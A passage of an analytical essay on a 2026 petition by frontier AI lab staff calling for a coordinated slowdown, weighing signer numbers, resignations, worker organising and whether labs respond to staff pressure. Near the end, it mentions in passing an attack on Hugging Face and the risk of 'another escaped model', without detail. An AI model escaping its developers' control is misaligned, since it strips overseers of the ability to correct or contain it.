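The LinkedIn headcounts are probably too high. Anthropic's own figure two months later, after more hiring, was about 5,300. In March, Glass.ai had found only about 11,000 employees at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI combined, which is hard to reconcile with more than 10,000 at OpenAI alone in July. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, 7% of them had signed. The DeepMind row is also flawed because it divides the number of signers from all of Google, including a Google Cloud executive, by the number of DeepMind staff.

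The order is still probably right, and it roughly matches the labs' reputations for safety. thezvi found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing from the list. Sorting would produce this pattern, with worried people gathering at Anthropic and avoiding xAI. But Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, and it's easier to sign when the chief executive already has. The people collecting signatures may also have had more friends at some labs than at others.

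### Who the signers were

Nobody can calculate a reliable signing rate for each type of job, because many signers gave no title and many others gave only "member of technical staff". Signers who gave more specific titles include recruiters, salespeople and product managers. At least six people at OpenAI gave titles in pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

Safety staff can't account for most of the signatures from Anthropic. If all 119 of the safety employees Glass.ai found there had signed, they would be 22% of the company's 533 signers. Even if Anthropic had twice as many safety staff and all of them had signed, more than half of the signers would have had other jobs. Some of those people may have joined Anthropic because they feared for the future. Still, many people outside the safety teams were willing to sign a petition expressing worry about AI, and the claim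 that safety-focused colleagues draw engineers is interesting only if it applies to such people.

A few of them build the models. Nick Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented that the models do more of his team's work every month, and that it would be prudent to have a way to slow down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, whom thezvi quotes, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

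People can be worried enough to sign and still not be ready to leave. One man wrote on the site that he feared Google, where he still worked, was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely. Among the people whose moves are described earlier, Jacob Coxon, Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai and Robert O'Callahan all signed and later resigned. Joel Pobar signed as a Meta employee, a year after leaving Anthropic for Meta. He evidently still thought the world might need a way to slow AI down, whatever his reasons for the move.

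Four resignations among 1,134 people is not many. Even at Anthropic's low turnover of about 11% a year, around 40 of the first-day signers would have left by the end of November for ordinary reasons. The list is more useful as a starting point for research. Because 867 of the first-day signers gave their names, someone could check in a year which of them have moved, and whether those who worked near safety researchers were more likely to have stayed.

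### What a signature means

The signers disagreed about a lot. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that some of their comments are close to objections. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a careful plan to a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban on AI development.

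They could all sign because the statement was mild. thezvi, who strongly supports it, thinks the organisers made the wording as strong as they could without losing important names. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused the organisers of "softpedaling" the danger. So a large number of signatures shows that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but it is much weaker evidence of how many want an actual slowdown.

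A missing signature reveals even less. An employee might have been on holiday, might dislike petitions, or might share Soares's view that this one was too weak. Another 190 people signed between the first day and early August, so their names were missing from the first list only because they hadn't got round to signing. Anyone who thought the petition was a bad idea could show it only by not signing, so the list doesn't distinguish opponents from other employees who didn't sign.

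Estimates of how many Anthropic employees agreed with the statement depend heavily on what share of those who agreed signed it on the first day. If one in five did, about 49% of the company agreed with it, but if half did, only about 20% agreed. The comparison between labs is just as uncertain. If Anthropic employees were twice as likely as OpenAI employees to sign a statement they agreed with, because Anthropic's chief executive had signed it, then the rate of agreement at Anthropic would be one and a half times OpenAI's rather than three times. Agreement across the field is probably much wider than these signature rates, given that 72% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research.

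Petitions can also change what employees know about each other. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about military uses of AI for a similar reason. They accused the government of playing their companies off against each other, which they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

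A petition with named signatories partly addresses Vojta Kovarik's worry that a company can deal with its objectors one at a time. An engineer at Anthropic who thought she was the only anxious person on her team could find a teammate's name on the list. She might then feel more at home there, or she might decide that things were worse than she had thought.

### After Coxon resigned

When Coxon left Anthropic in September, one of his former colleagues wrote in a group chat that he had only said publicly what they had all been saying. A New York Times article reprinted in the Irish Times, based on interviews with a dozen employees, described similar conversations at OpenAI, Meta and Google. Staff discussed how to organise in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of those interviewed said some workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

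Two days after Coxon's post, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Its founders want stronger safeguards and to help workers act together to hold a company to its safety promises. Mishkin suggested that people at AI companies might be asking whether to leave, but she also encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

A group like this might keep some engineers in their jobs, because someone with allies and a plan has more reason to stay than someone who feels she can't change anything alone. This would be an unusual colleague effect, since her colleagues would be keeping her at the lab by helping her oppose its management. So far there is no public evidence that anyone has stayed for this reason, and the article gives no membership figure for the coalition.

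Other employees did speak out under their own names. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Steele, Kirsch and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, had all signed the July statement, so they were existing supporters who had become blunter. The interviews probably also overrepresent worried people, since engineers who are content with their jobs have little reason to attend a private dinner about stopping their work, or to tell a reporter about one.

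By late November the reported demands had grown. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, recalls a report by Madison Mills that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their labs' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Some wanted to stop training new models. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had delayed its releases and the pretraining of its next model, but he did not confirm the employees' views, and "many" could mean fifty people or two thousand.

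Staff who oppose a slowdown are harder to find in this coverage, although some signers set clear limits on what they would support. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, reassured "accelerationist" followers, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, that signing the July statement didn't mean wanting to stop. The employee also promised to fight any pause that threatened to last forever. If leogao is right that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take existential risk seriously, most of his colleagues may think the argument over a slowdown doesn't concern them.

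### Whether labs fear losing their staff

Employees at technology companies had forced concessions before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In 2020 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that AI workers had unusual bargaining power because their skills were scarce.

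Brookings' *Researchers United*, by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, makes the same case about the frontier labs. An accomplished AI technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but he thinks that losing staff could still be fatal for a lab, and that executives privately admit how powerful their employees are. He concedes that when people resign because they can't change a company's direction, others replace them.

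A shortage of engineers gives petitioners power only if they are themselves hard to replace and willing to leave. A lab could replace most of its 500 or 1,000 petitioners at some cost, but it might struggle without the few who understand its training runs. Executives can safely ignore an engineer's signature if they think she will stay for her shares or for the work. The July statement was a strange threat because some of its most senior signatories were the executives it would have had to frighten.

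This leverage may not last. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote beside his signature that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gives Claude instructions and it runs the experiments. If the labs automate AI research, as the signers expect, they will depend less on the researchers who might object to it.

The best reporting on whether labs give way to their staff is Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. The company also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

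The investor's remark is the most direct support for the idea that labs respond because they fear losing people, but it comes from one unnamed person who doesn't run a lab. An OpenAI spokesperson offered Curi a different explanation, saying that the company welcomes internal debate but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies. OpenAI had also just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. If the allegation is true, the firings may have had nothing to do with dissent, but they would still make a nervous colleague hesitate to pass a document to a reporter.

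The executives don't mention retention in their public statements. In July, Sam Altman told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest", and said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September he told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down if its rivals did too. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes him as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

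The executives' silence about retention is weak evidence that it didn't influence them, since no chief executive wants to admit giving in to staff pressure. But they may also have acted because they agreed with their employees. Amodei, for example, had been warning about AI for years before anyone at Anthropic signed a petition. Wiblin, who believes that labs fear losing staff, also thinks pressure on labs works partly because many people inside them want to do the right thing.

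### Other reasons to slow down

The staff who signed the petition asked for something the labs had commercial reasons to want. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. A government-backed scheme would remove that problem and also bind competitors, including the Chinese start-ups whose models might overtake American ones during a pause. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large labs can afford to follow.

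The labs also faced pressure from Congress, where members of both parties called for investigations after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's warning. Companies that had come to see regulation as inevitable tried to shape it. The labs also needed to raise money. A delay could cost a lab revenue just as it was selling shares to the public, but another escaped model could do the lab far more damage.

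These pressures came too close together for their timing to show which of them influenced the delay. In November 2026, the Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, Anthropic's shares began trading, and Mills reported that some Anthropic staff wanted to stop training new models. Amodei announced the six-week delay on November 30. To tell whether he was worried about losing researchers, one would need to know what they had told him beforehand and whether any had job offers elsewhere.
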